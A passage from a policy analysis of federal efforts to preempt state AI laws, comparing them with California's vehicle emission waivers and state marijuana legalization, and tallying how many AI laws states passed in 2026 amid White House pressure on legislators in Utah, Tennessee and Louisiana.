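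FCC Chairman Brendan Carr has 90 days to start a proceeding after the Commerce Department publishes its list of state laws, which does not appear to have come out. FedScoop's *Brendan Carr says FCC will be 'open-minded' on Trump order* (2025) incorrectly reported that the 90 days began with the order. Carr may start earlier, since the order sets only a deadline.

The FCC does not appear to have opened a proceeding on a disclosure standard by early December 2026, and Broadband Breakfast mentioned none in its account of the year's federal moves against state AI laws. After a House hearing in January, a congressman asked Carr in writing what the FCC could do about overbearing state and local barriers. In *Responses to Questions for the Record*, Carr (2026) cited rulemakings on barriers to building networks and did not mention AI. The FCC also has not decided the AI questions in its two 2025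 inquiries, although EPIC (2026) and other opponents filed replies by mid-January.

If Carr opens the proceeding, he can draw on one useful precedent from the net neutrality cases. When the FCC repealed its rules in 2017, it kept a requirement that internet providers publish their speeds, prices and methods of managing traffic. The *Mozilla* judges upheld that requirement even though internet access was by then classified as an information service. They relied on Section 257 of the Communications Act, which had required the FCC to find and report on barriers that keep small businesses out of "telecommunications services and information services".

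The FCC's best argument is probably that AI models are information services, as the attorneys general themselves insist, and that it needs disclosures from developers to see whether small companies can compete. But Congress wrote Section 257 for the communications industry and told the FCC to remove the barriers facing small companies with powers it held elsewhere in the act. Congress has since replaced the reporting duty the judges relied on. The same judges refused to let the FCC turn its policy on internet access into a ban on state rules.

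A standard that covered only phone companies' own use of AI would rest on much safer authority, but it would not affect SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because neither law is about phone companies.

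## What does the fight over California's car emission rules show?

The fight shows that a president can suspend a state's rules through an agency if Congress gave that agency authority over them, but the next president can restore them the same way. Since 2007 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has refused, granted, withdrawn and restored California's permission to limit greenhouse gases from cars. Congress canceled the state's newest permissions in June 2025, and no court had restored them by early December 2026.

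### The bargain Congress made

In the mid-1960s, carmakers faced a new federal emissions law and a growing number of state ones. Congress worried about a patchwork of state rules, much as the White House does about AI, and passed a statute in 1967. Section 209(a) of the Clean Air Act now bars states from adopting "any standard relating to the control of emissions from new motor vehicles". This is express preemption, and it doesn't depend on what an agency thinks of any particular state law.

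Congress made an exception for California, which had the country's worst smog and had begun controlling it before the federal government did. Under section 209(b), the state can ask EPA to waive the ban. EPA must agree unless it finds that California arbitrarily judged its standards to be at least as protective as the federal ones, that the state does not need its own standards "to meet compelling and extraordinary conditions", or that those standards give carmakers too little time or require infeasible technology.

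In 1977 Congress added section 177, which lets other states adopt California's standards if they copy them exactly and give manufacturers two years' notice. A carmaker therefore faces at most two sets of rules. By May 2025, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted some of California's standards, according to *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. California regulators estimated that the states following their rules had about 40 percent of new car and light truck registrations. The Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025) counted more than 100 waivers, and EPA has refused a request in full only once.

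### The greenhouse gas waiver

That refusal concerned California's first greenhouse gas standards for cars. The state applied in December 2005. Stephen Johnson, who ran EPA under President George W. Bush, announced his decision in December 2007 and issued it formally in March 2008. He reasoned that California did not need its own standards because climate change is a global problem. He also said that a new national fuel economy law was better than "a confusing patchwork of state rules".

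The dispute was partly about how to judge California's need for its own rules. EPA had usually asked whether the state needed its own emissions program as a whole, which is easy to show given Los Angeles's smog. Johnson asked whether it needed the greenhouse gas standards in particular.

Within a week of taking office, President Barack Obama told EPA to reconsider, and the agency published its approval on 8 July 2009. It went back to judging California's program as a whole. It also found that opponents had not disproved the state's evidence of local harms such as worse ozone, shrinking snowpack and wildfires. In January 2013, EPA approved further standards for model years up to 2025, including a requirement to sell some zero-emission cars.

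Under President Donald Trump, EPA proposed in August 2018 to withdraw the greenhouse gas and zero-emission parts of the 2013 waiver. It relied on the "compelling and extraordinary conditions" test, as Johnson had, according to *Proposed California Waiver Withdrawal*, from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets fuel economy standards. EPA made the withdrawal final on 27 September 2019. It had never withdrawn a waiver before, and section 209 describes how EPA grants a waiver but not how it might withdraw one. *California & the Waiver* (2019), from the California Air Resources Board, the state's air pollution regulator, called the federal arguments "hollow".

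President Joe Biden's EPA restored the waiver on 14 March 2022. Among other problems with the withdrawal, it cited how long the agency had waited after 2013 to reverse its decision.

### The fuel economy rule

In 2019, NHTSA added a second ground for preemption that would have blocked California's rules even if EPA later restored the waiver. A 1975 fuel economy statute bars states from adopting laws "related to fuel economy standards". NHTSA issued a regulation declaring that this ban covers state limits on carbon dioxide from cars and state requirements to sell zero-emission cars.

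A state limit on a gasoline car's carbon dioxide emissions is in effect a fuel economy standard, because burning a gallon of gasoline releases about 8,900 grams of carbon dioxide and no device on a car removes it. A car that gets 30 miles per gallon emits about 297 grams per mile. To meet a limit of 200 grams per mile, a gasoline car has to get about 44.5 miles per gallon.

California's defenders answered with an argument that two federal judges had accepted in 2007, in suits carmakers brought in Vermont and California. The same fuel economy law requires NHTSA to consider other federal vehicle standards. The judges reasoned that a California standard with an EPA waiver counts as one of these, so Congress can't have meant to forbid it.

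NHTSA repealed the regulation in December 2021. It doubted that Congress had given it power to issue binding rules on what the statute preempts, the same problem the FDA had in *Wyeth v. Levine*. The statute's own ban remains, however, and a court could still read it as NHTSA did in 2019.

No court ruled on whether either half of the 2019 action was lawful, though the withdrawal lasted about two and a half years. California and more than twenty other states had sued, but the appeals court in Washington paused the cases in February 2021 so the new administration could reconsider.

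| Reversal | Final action | Time since the new president took office |
|---|---|---|
| Obama's EPA grants the waiver that Bush's refused | 8 July 2009 | 5½ months |
| Trump's EPA withdraws the waiver, and NHTSA claims fuel economy preemption | 27 September 2019 | 32 months |
| Biden's NHTSA repeals its preemption rule | 29 December 2021 | 11 months |
| Biden's EPA restores the waiver | 14 March 2022 | Almost 14 months |
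| Trump signs Congress's cancellation of three newer waivers | 12 June 2025 | Almost 5 months |

Agency dates are Federal Register publication dates. Obama's EPA could move quickly because it already had California's request and a complete record. The EPA in Trump's first term had to propose the withdrawal, take public comments and explain why it no longer agreed with its earlier findings.

### What the carmakers did

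Carmakers plan models years ahead, so they struggle to design cars for a rule that might change at the next election. Under a 2009 deal, they dropped their lawsuits against the state standards, the federal government adopted national greenhouse gas standards, and California agreed to treat cars that met the national standards as meeting its own.

Automakers split over EPA's withdrawal of California's waiver. Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen announced an outline agreement with California in July 2019, two months before EPA acted. In August 2020 they and Volvo signed binding agreements to cut greenhouse gas emissions from their cars nationwide by 3.7 percent a year through model year 2026, partly through credits for electric cars. The federal standards that Trump's agencies had adopted that spring required 1.5 percent a year. Because the agreements were contracts, California could rely on them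 without a waiver. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the companies had already invested in cleaner fleets and saw growing demand for electric cars.

Federal officials tried to discourage the deal. In September 2019 lawyers at EPA and the Transportation Department warned California that the deal appeared to violate federal law, and the Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation of the four companies. It closed the investigation the following February without bringing a case.

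General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler took Trump's side in court. General Motors withdrew from the litigation in November 2020, less than three weeks after Biden's election, and the others left soon after he took office. Both groups seem to have based their decisions on how long they expected the federal policy to last.

The contracts faced a harder test in Trump's second term. In 2023, large truck makers had promised California that they would follow its truck rules even if the rules were overturned. In August 2025, two months after Congress canceled the waivers, four of the truck makers sued to get out of the promise, and the Justice Department joined them. In October, a federal judge barred California from enforcing the deal while the case continued. A state's contract with companies protects its rules from a change in federal policy only as long as the companies still want the deal.

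### Congress cancels the newer waivers

During Biden's term, the EPA granted the three waivers that Congress later canceled. The best known, described in Jones Day's *Active Battle Over the California Clean Air Act Waiver Continues* (2025), let California require that zero-emission models make up a rising share of new car sales, from 35 percent in 2026 to 100 percent in 2035. The others covered sales of electric trucks and smog-forming pollution from truck engines. The EPA could have tried to withdraw the waivers itself, as it had done with an earlier one in 2019, but Trump's officials turned to Congress because a later EPA could not easily reverse its decision.

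The Congressional Review Act of 1996 requires agencies to report new rules to Congress, which can then cancel them by a simple majority in each house, without the 60 votes the Senate needs to end debate on most other bills. If the president signs the cancellation, the agency may not issue a rule that is "substantially the same" unless Congress passes a law allowing it. A future EPA that wanted to grant California the same waivers would therefore need an act of Congress first.

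The Congressional Review Act covers rules that apply generally. A waiver is a decision on one state's application, and EPA had written for years that its waivers were not rules. In February 2025 it sent the three waivers to Congress as rules anyway. The Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress on what the act covers, said the waivers were not rules, and the Senate parliamentarian agreed. Senate Republicans got around that advice in May by voting to adopt their own interpretation of when the act's fast procedure applies. The Senate then voted narrowly to cancel all three waivers, and Trump signed the resolutions on 12 June.

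California and ten other states sued the same day. They argue that Congress used a statute that did not apply and that EPA relabeled the waivers as a pretext, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *California v. United States*. EPA answered, "California lost a vote in Congress. That does not violate the law," according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Defends Move to Deny California's Vehicle Emissions Waivers* (2025).

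Judge Haywood Gilliam heard the government's request to dismiss the case on 19 February 2026. California Insider's *Federal Judge Grapples With California Emissions Standards Repealed by Congress* reports that he saw "some irregularity" in what Congress had done but suggested that the states' theory was legally untested. *Calif. EV Waiver Fight Faces 'Significant' Hurdles, Judge Says* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Gilliam also said some of their claims faced "a significant challenge" from a 2019 Ninth Circuit precedent. In that case, the court rejected a challenge to Congress's cancellation of a federal rule on hunting in Alaska's wildlife refuges.

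In July the Ninth Circuit let groups representing carmakers and dealers join the case on the government's side. The suit was still pending in early November.

The federal government will probably win this case. Both houses voted for the resolutions and the president signed them, so they are laws, and judges are very reluctant to ask whether Congress followed its own procedures. Congress could also have passed the same text as an ordinary bill. The states can fairly answer that such a bill would have failed because it needed 60 votes in the Senate, but that threshold is a Senate rule, and the Constitution lets the Senate change its rules.

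### The second round in 2026

California still had its older waivers and told carmakers that the standards under them applied again. On 12 June 2026 EPA sent four of these waiver decisions to Congress: the 2009 waiver, the 2013 waiver, the 2022 restoration of the 2013 waiver, and one on small engines such as those in lawn mowers. In July it added two on ships and harbor craft. The oldest had been in effect for nearly seventeen years, but Congress's time limit for using the fast procedure starts when it receives an agency's report, and EPA had not reported any of them before.

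The state sued over the first four on 22 June, before Congress could vote. Judge Beryl Howell granted California a preliminary injunction on 2 September. In each of the four decisions, EPA had stated that the Congressional Review Act did not apply because the waiver was "not a rule". EPA told the judge that it had not reclassified anything and had only sent a report. Howell called this an invitation to "engage in Orwellian doublethink" and found that the relabeling was an agency action she could review. On 11 September she ruled the same way on the ship and harbor craft waivers.

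The administration appealed on 15 September. Shepardson (2026), in *Trump administration appeals ruling blocking EPA*, wrote that a successful repeal would indefinitely stop California from regulating tailpipe emissions. By 4 November the Senate had not voted and had effectively run out of time under its rules, according to Shepardson (2026), in *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*. That day, Majority Leader John Thune and other Republican senators asked the appeals court to reverse Howell, arguing that she had interfered with the Senate's control of its own procedures despite a statute that expressly limits courts.

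That limit is the weak point in her ruling. The Congressional Review Act bars judicial review of any "determination, finding, action, or omission" under it. In 2009 the same appeals court relied on those words when it refused to hear a complaint that an agency had failed to report a rule. Howell reasons that an agency can't put an ordinary decision beyond review by sending it to Congress under the wrong label. Her case is also easier to decide than Gilliam's because Congress had not yet passed anything, so she could act against an agency without setting aside a law.

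### Does EPA's decision not to regulate still block the states?

On 12 February 2026 EPA repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. The finding was the legal basis for federal greenhouse gas limits on vehicles, and EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says that the agency eliminated all of those limits too. The repeal took effect on 20 April. EPA now reads the Clean Air Act as giving it no power to regulate greenhouse gases from new vehicles in response to global climate change.

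The EPA also maintains that states may not fill the gap in federal greenhouse gas rules. *EPA Strikes at the Roots of Federal GHG Regulations*, by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, expected opponents to fight that position in court. The EPA's position looks like the FCC's claim that it could bar state net neutrality rules after repealing its own, which the FCC lost in *Mozilla v. FCC*.

EPA has a better argument than the FCC had, because it can point to section 209(a), which bans state standards on emissions from new vehicles even when there is no federal standard for the same gas. If states could limit every pollutant that EPA doesn't regulate, carmakers might have to meet dozens of different limits, which Congress set out to prevent in 1967. According to *EPA's proposed Endangerment Finding rescission* (Engels, Kranz and Mergen, 2025), an analysis of the draft rule, EPA also says that it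 can still regulate pollutants for their local and regional effects and that some of these may be greenhouse gases.

The states can reply that EPA's position is inconsistent. If carbon dioxide is outside the part of the act that covers car emissions, then a state limit on it is arguably not an emission standard under section 209(a). If it is inside, EPA should have the power to regulate it. If a court accepted EPA's position in full, new cars would face no federal limit on carbon dioxide and states could not set their own, a result Congress never expressly voted for.

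EPA's reading of the text seems the stronger of the two on cars, but only while section 209(a) applies. The repeal may help the states on other measures. Georgetown Law's *After EPA's Repeal of the Endangerment Finding* argues that people suing over climate damage under state law now have a stronger case that federal regulation no longer occupies the field. That argument has not worked everywhere. The federal judges who ruled against New York's climate law in August and September 2026 relied on the Clean Air Act even though the repeal had taken effect. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) expected the challenges to the repeal itself to reach the Supreme Court.

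### What carries over to AI

Under the Clean Air Act, a state car standard is illegal until EPA approves it. State AI laws need no such approval and remain legal until a valid federal law displaces them. When EPA withdrew California's waiver in 2019, the Act's ban applied again, so the agency did not need to create any preemption of its own. No federal agency, including the Commerce Department, the FCC and the FTC, can do the same to SB 53, California's frontier-model law, because the state never sought federal permission that could be withdrawn.

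The 2019 withdrawal therefore makes the administration's task on AI look easier than it is. EPA had a statute that specifically addressed car emissions and barred state rules, and it had fifty years of experience in judging California's requests. It still took 32 months to complete the withdrawal, which the next administration undid in less than 14. An agency that tried to preempt AI laws would have none of these advantages and would face a harder fight in court.

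The Congressional Review Act doesn't help the administration against state AI laws either. It lets Congress cancel the acts of federal agencies, and SB 53, unlike EPA's waivers, is an act of California's legislature. To displace SB 53, Congress would have to pass an ordinary statute, which would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, or put preemption in a budget bill, as the backers of the failed 2025 moratorium tried to do.

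The carmakers' behavior is a less reliable guide to how AI developers would respond. Ford and Honda had good reason to keep to California's standards during the withdrawal, because a car designed for weaker rules might reach showrooms after the stronger ones had returned. An AI developer can change how a chatbot behaves, or stop publishing a safety document, within weeks, so it could take advantage of a federal measure too short-lived to help a carmaker. But publishing a document costs far less than redesigning an engine, so a developer also has less to gain by stopping.

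## What does state marijuana legalization show?

State marijuana legalization shows that a strict federal law can fail to stop the states if federal officials cannot enforce it without state help. It also shows that a policy memo settles little, because legalization kept spreading while the Justice Department changed its instructions to prosecutors four times. States with AI laws can take only limited encouragement from this, because they impose duties on companies, while marijuana states removed their own penalties. The Constitution gives a state much more protection when it declines to punish people than when it regulates them.

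### A valid federal ban

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five schedules, mainly by their potential for abuse and their accepted medical uses. Congress put marijuana in Schedule I, the strictest, which makes it a federal crime to grow, sell or possess the drug outside approved research. California voters legalized medical use anyway in 1996.

In August 2002, federal agents and county deputies came to the home of Diane Monson, a California patient who grew six marijuana plants. The deputies concluded that she was obeying state law. After a three-hour standoff, the federal agents destroyed the plants. Monson and another patient, Angel Raich, sued, arguing that Congress's power over interstate commerce did not cover marijuana that nobody sold or took out of the state. The Supreme Court ruled against them 6 to 3 in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005). Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned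 that homegrown marijuana, taken together, could affect the national market, so Congress could ban all of it.

The ruling removed any doubt that the federal ban was valid everywhere, but it did not stop legalization. By March 2026, 40 states allowed medical use and 24 allowed recreational use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Status of Marijuana and the Policy Gap with States* (2026). No state had reversed legalization.

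### Why the ban did not displace state laws

The anti-commandeering rule kept Congress from ordering the states to ban marijuana. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), two sheriffs challenged a federal gun law that made local police run background checks on handgun buyers. The Supreme Court held that Congress may not make state officers carry out a federal program. Federal agents could destroy Monson's plants themselves, but under this rule they could not make the deputies help.

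*Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the sports betting case, extended the rule to federal laws that forbid a state to act. Justice Samuel Alito saw no real difference between ordering a legislature to pass a law and ordering it not to. Sacco (2022) pointed out in *The Evolution of Marijuana as a Controlled Substance* that the same reasoning arguably protects a state that repeals its marijuana ban.

Congress had also provided, in section 903, that the drug statute displaces a state law only if there is a "positive conflict" between them, so that the two "cannot consistently stand together". Courts have mostly found no such conflict, because anyone can obey both governments by not using marijuana. When San Diego County objected to issuing identity cards to patients, a California appeals court ruled in 2008 that federal law does not forbid issuing them.

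States lost in court when their laws required somebody to commit a federal crime. Colorado's highest court struck down a provision that made police return seized marijuana to patients whom a jury had acquitted, because returning it counted as distribution under federal law. Maine's highest court would not let the state make an employer pay for an injured worker's marijuana. Oregon's highest court went further in 2010, holding that a state could not affirmatively authorize medical use, but an Arizona court later called the line between authorizing and decriminalizing "primarily semantic".

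The federal government also had too few agents to replace state police. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) has fewer than 5,000 special agents. About 44 million Americans used marijuana in a typical month of 2024, or more than 8,800 for each agent. State and local police make most possession arrests, so most enforcement ended when a state repealed its own ban. Attorney General Jeff Sessions, who opposed legalization, said in 2018 that federal officers could not take over routine cases even if they wanted to.

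In December 2014 two neighboring states, Nebraska and Oklahoma, asked the Supreme Court to strike down Colorado's system for licensing marijuana businesses, which federal agents could not do. They complained that the drug was crossing their borders and burdening their police and jails. The Obama administration advised the Court not to take the case. In March 2016 the Court refused to hear it, without explanation and over the dissent of Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito.

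That refusal did not decide whether federal law preempted Colorado's system. In 2017 a federal appeals court also held that people living near a Colorado growing site could not sue to have the state's law declared preempted, because the federal drug statute gave them no right of their own to enforce. Only the federal government had a realistic chance of bringing such a case, and it never did.

### Four memos to prosecutors

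The Justice Department instead used memos to tell federal prosecutors which marijuana cases deserved their time. Sacco traces the four main ones.

| Memo | Instruction to federal prosecutors | States allowing recreational use at the time |
|---|---|---|
| October 2009, Deputy Attorney General David Ogden | Do not focus on people in "clear and unambiguous compliance" with state medical marijuana laws | 0 |
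| June 2011, Deputy Attorney General James Cole | Growers and sellers can face prosecution even if they follow state law | 0 |
| August 2013, Cole again | Concentrate on eight concerns, such as sales to minors, gang profits and shipments to other states | 2 |
| January 2018, Attorney General Jeff Sessions | Drop the earlier memos and use the department's general charging principles | 8 |

Many growers and sellers took Ogden's memo as permission. Colorado had about 5,000 registered patients at the start of 2009 and more than 100,000 by the end of 2010, although looser state rules contributed to the increase. Cole wrote his 2011 memo to correct that reading of Ogden's. That October, the four U.S. attorneys in California announced a crackdown and threatened landlords who rented to dispensaries, and many dispensaries closed. But state laws stayed in place, and 13 months later voters in Colorado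 and Washington became the first to legalize recreational use.

The department issued Cole's 2013 memo in response to those two votes. It told the governors that it would not challenge their laws for the time being, because it expected the states to regulate strictly. Colorado's recreational stores opened in January 2014, and voters in six more states had approved recreational use by the end of 2016. States wrote rules that addressed Cole's concerns, for example by requiring businesses to track each plant from seed to sale. The memo influenced how states designed their markets more than whether they created them.

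Sessions withdrew the memos three days after California's recreational stores opened. He did not order prosecutors to bring any cases, and the U.S. attorney in Colorado said the same day that his office's approach would not change. Vermont's legislature legalized recreational use that month. Cory Gardner, a Republican senator from Colorado, blocked Justice Department nominees until April, when President Donald Trump assured him that the federal government would leave the state's marijuana industry alone.

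William Barr, who replaced Sessions, disliked ignoring federal law but told senators that he did not intend to pursue companies that had relied on Cole's memo. The memo never had legal force and had been withdrawn a year earlier, but it still limited what Barr was willing to do because businesses had invested based on it.

Federal courts sentenced about 7,000 people for marijuana trafficking in 2012 and roughly 1,000 in 2021, and the number kept falling after Sessions rescinded the memos. The memos explain only part of the decline. Many of the earlier cases involved smuggling from Mexico, which shrank as Americans bought more marijuana grown in the United States.

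### The budget rider

Congress gave medical marijuana firmer protection in December 2014 through a rider, a provision attached to a spending law. The rider bars the Justice Department from using its money to prevent listed states from "implementing their own laws" on medical marijuana. Congress has renewed it for every fiscal year since.

The department at first read the rider as protecting only state governments, and it kept prosecuting growers and sellers. Defendants from California and Washington asked the Ninth Circuit to stop their cases. In *United States v. McIntosh* (2016), the court reasoned that a state cannot put a medical marijuana law into practice if federal prosecutors charge people for doing what the law permits. It held that the department could not spend money on prosecuting anyone who strictly complied with state law. The First Circuit adopted a slightly looser standard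 in 2022, holding that a defendant should not lose this protection over a minor technical violation. The growers in that case still lost, because they had supplied people who were not patients under Maine law.

Unlike a memo, the rider can be enforced by defendants in court. The Congressional Research Service's *Funding Limits on Federal Prosecutions of State-Legal Medical Marijuana* (2024) describes its large gaps. The rider does not cover recreational marijuana, so businesses in that market depend on prosecutors' restraint. It also gives nobody immunity. The Ninth Circuit warned in *McIntosh* that if Congress restored the funding, prosecutors could bring cases over conduct up to five years old.

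### John Ashcroft's reading of the drug law

A dispute over assisted dying is the closest precedent for preempting a state law by reinterpreting an old federal one. In 1994, Oregon voters passed a law that lets doctors prescribe lethal medication to certain terminally ill patients who ask for it. The drugs are in Schedule II, so doctors need a federal registration to prescribe them. A 1971 regulation requires every such prescription to serve "a legitimate medical purpose".

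In 1997 members of Congress urged the DEA to act against the Oregon doctors. Attorney General Janet Reno concluded in 1998 that the drug statute did not let the agency "displace the states as the primary regulators of the medical profession". Bills to grant that power failed. John Ashcroft, who as a senator had supported efforts to curtail assisted suicide, became attorney general in 2001. That November, without consulting Oregon, he announced that assisting suicide was not a legitimate medical purpose and that doctors who prescribed drugs for it were breaking federal law.

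Oregon sued and won at every level. The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006) 6 to 3, based on the powers Congress had given the attorney general. He could make rules about registering doctors and scheduling drugs. But he had to weigh five factors before taking away a single doctor's registration, and he had to hold a hearing and accept the health secretary's scientific findings before changing a single drug's schedule. Justice Anthony Kennedy found it implausible that Congress had let the attorney general turn a whole category of medical practice into a crime without following either procedure.

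The government argued that judges should defer to Ashcroft's interpretation of his own department's regulation. Kennedy replied that the regulation merely repeated the statute's words, so the attorney general had no special authority to interpret them. Without deference, Ashcroft had to persuade the Court, and he failed. Kennedy read the statute as a law against drug dealing and addiction that otherwise left medicine to the states. In his *Gonzales v. Oregon* dissent, Scalia (2006) called the majority's reasoning "question-begging". He thought a legitimate medical purpose plainly excluded causing death, a view that most states and medical associations shared at the time.

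The Court had upheld the federal marijuana ban under the same statute only seven months earlier, in *Raich*. Thomas, who dissented in both cases, found the two results hard to reconcile. They can be reconciled by who made each decision. Congress itself had banned marijuana, while only an attorney general had decided that the drug law prohibited assisted suicide.

The FTC would face a similar problem with its theory that state AI laws can force companies to deceive people. Like Ashcroft, it would be applying a general phrase from an old statute to a subject that Congress has declined to take from the states. It has a better starting point because Congress let it define deceptive practices by rule, but its proposed policy statement does not use that power. The courts kept Ashcroft's announcement from taking effect during the litigation, and 37 Oregon patients used the state law in 2004.

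### Rescheduling in 2026

A week after Trump signed the December 2025 order against state AI laws, he signed another telling the attorney general to finish moving marijuana to Schedule III, which is for drugs that have accepted medical uses and carries lighter controls. In April 2026 Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche immediately moved marijuana in FDA-approved drugs and marijuana covered by a state medical license to that schedule. The Justice Department (2026) described this as recognizing the states' "longstanding regulation of medical marijuana". A marijuana plant's federal status can therefore depend on whether its grower holds a state license.

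Blanche avoided the usual hearing by relying on a part of the drug statute that lets the attorney general schedule drugs to meet treaty obligations. Opponents including Nebraska, Indiana, and Louisiana (*Petition for Review*, 2026) challenged the order in the federal appeals court in Washington. According to Ropes & Gray's *Clearing the Haze* (2026), they argue that so large a change needs clearer authorization from Congress, and that the order treats chemically identical products differently. On 9 September the court refused to suspend the order while it considers the case (Cannabis Business Times, *Federal Court Denies Anti-Rescheduling Parties' Motion to Stay Schedule III Cannabis Order*).

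Medical marijuana businesses want the new status partly because federal tax law denies ordinary business deductions to companies that sell Schedule I drugs. To get the order's protections, they must register with the DEA. By the end of October, the agency had begun approving more than 900 dispensaries (Zimmermann 2026, *DEA begins granting federal approval to over 900 medical marijuana dispensaries*). It had also rejected applicants in at least six states and Washington, D.C. (Angell 2026, *DEA Is Rejecting Medical Marijuana Businesses That Want Federal Rescheduling Protections*).

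Recognition has brought federal control into markets that states had run alone for decades. In *DEA's Medical Cannabis Rules Are Working As Intended*, the industry commentator Max Jackson (2026) complained that rules suited to pharmaceutical companies were damaging state medical markets. The DEA also depends on the states. In *DEA Should Coordinate With State Officials*, Schauer (2026) wrote for an association of state regulators that the change could not succeed without the regulators' systems.

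Recreational marijuana remains in Schedule I. A DEA hearing on moving all marijuana still in that schedule ended on 15 July, and both sides had filed final briefs by early November (Angell 2026, *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing*). The judge had not yet made a recommendation.

### What carries over to AI

State marijuana legalization suggests that federal statements about enforcement have lasting effects only if people act on them. Sessions could withdraw Cole's memo in a day, but he could not undo the stores, jobs and tax revenue that had grown under it, and a senator from his own party defended them. An FTC policy statement on AI would be just as easy to withdraw, and would have a lasting effect mainly if companies changed their products, or legislatures dropped bills, while it was in force.

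State AI laws are less likely than marijuana legalization to create businesses that will defend them. Legalization produced an industry whose survival depends on state law. AI laws mostly put costs on an industry that would exist without them, and companies in that industry often want the laws eliminated. Some companies are exceptions, such as the developer Anthropic, which endorsed California's SB 53 before it passed. But a legislator defending SB 53 cannot point to thousands of local businesses that would close if a court struck it down.

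The federal government had a valid statute against marijuana but too few agents to enforce it, whereas it has no statute preempting state AI laws and would need hardly any agents to enforce one. A state AI law often depends on one attorney general to enforce it against a small number of large companies, so a single injunction could end most enforcement.

The anti-commandeering rule would not protect state AI laws from such a statute. In *Murphy*, Alito explained that preemption is valid when the federal law "regulates the conduct of private actors, not the States". His example was the airline deregulation law, which in effect gave airlines a right to set their own fares. Congress could give AI developers a similar right to operate without certain state requirements. A state would still not have to help enforce federal AI policy, but it could no longer punish developers for violating the preempted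 requirements.

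## Have states passed fewer or weaker AI laws?

States passed slightly fewer AI laws in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025, and fewer states passed any. Apparently no court had struck down a state law because of the December 2025 order, and no state had lost broadband money over it, so any effect on legislatures came through pressure. The best-documented cases are in Republican-led states, where White House officials contacted legislators about particular bills.

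### What the counts show

*Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, by Brennen (2026), director of New York University's Center on Technology Policy, counts 109 AI laws that states had enacted by 1 July 2026, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025.

Other trackers report very different totals. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* uses a broad definition that includes self-driving cars, study committees and budget items for AI education. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) covers only bills that could affect how companies develop or use AI.

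| Tracker | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Brennen | 159 laws, 121 of them by 1 July | 109 laws by 1 July |
| MultiState | 145 laws from 1,208 bills | 1,561 bills by March |
| Future of Privacy Forum | 20 laws from 210 bills | No comparable count |

The March figure, from MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026), already exceeded the total for all of 2025, so the order did not stop legislators from filing bills.

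None of these totals measures how strong the laws are. A law creating a study committee counts as much as New York's RAISE Act, and Colorado's rewrite of its AI Act adds one to the 2026 total even though the new law requires less of companies. The totals also miss any bill that nobody filed for fear of the White House. MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* reports that 67 of the year's new laws dealt with deepfakes and only 28 put mandates on the private sector. A drop of 12 laws could therefore mean 12 fewer laws on deepfakes or 12 fewer that put mandates on companies.

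The number of states passing AI laws fell further, from 39 by mid-2025 to 29 by mid-2026. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, which could explain a drop of up to four states. The rest of the drop is harder to explain, and Brennen thinks federal pressure may have played a part.

### Utah and Tennessee

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, sponsored HB 286, which would have required frontier AI developers to publish safety and child-protection plans and protected employees who reported dangers. A House committee approved it unanimously, according to the law firm Mintz (2026). On 12 February 2026 the White House sent the Republican majority leader of the state Senate a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026). It calls the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda, and gives no legal objection.

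A source told Axios that officials had already spent two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill without proposing any changes that would satisfy them (*Scoop*, 2026). Governor Spencer Cox thought AI regulation should be left to the states, but the bill never reached a vote on the House floor. Fiefia told NPR that he blamed the White House (*Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI*, 2026). Melissa McKay, whose child-safety group supported the bill, told Axios that the memo had created enough confusion "to doom it".

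Ken Yager, a Republican state senator in Tennessee, proposed transparency rules for AI companies similar to those in California and New York. On 7 April he told a public committee hearing that his bill "was amended at the suggestion of the White House" after a phone call that morning. The new version covered "only chatbots". Axios reported the exchange in another *Scoop* (2026), which also found that a similar Nebraska bill was narrowed to chatbots after White House officials spoke to lawmakers there. A source familiar with the talks described them as part of broader conversations about the president's priorities.

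### Louisiana and the broadband money

Legislators in Louisiana said they were giving up AI bills to protect broadband funds. Six confirmed in interviews that they were shelving seven of the session's nearly 20 AI bills (Louisiana Illuminator, *Louisiana scraps some, but not all, AI proposals after Trump threats*, 2026). Jay Luneau, a Democratic senator, dropped a bill on how health insurers use AI because it might violate the order and cost the state money. Vincent Cox, a Republican representative, dropped two after the governor's office asked him to. "As much as I like the bill, rural Louisiana needs that broadband money," he said.

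Broadband Breakfast's *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding*, which drew partly on the news site NOLA.com, adds that Governor Jeff Landry had told Vincent Cox that Trump administration officials opposed Cox's bills. One would have protected musicians from AI copies of their voices, and the other would have made employers disclose their use of automation. Neither resembles the frontier-model laws the White House criticizes most.

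At that point Commerce had not published a list of onerous laws or any condition on the money. One of the seven shelved bills would have limited how chatbots interact with children, although the White House had said ten days earlier that Congress should not stop states from protecting children. One chamber did unanimously pass three bills on AI and sexual images of minors.

The sponsors filed their bills in February or later, at least seven weeks after Trump signed the order, so the order alone had not deterred them. Vincent Cox said legislators "started to hear the grumblings after the bills were filed". Cameron Henry, the Republican president of the state Senate, spoke to the White House twice by phone and gave officials a list of bills to review, according to the radio station ALT 92.3. The calls seem to have deterred legislators.

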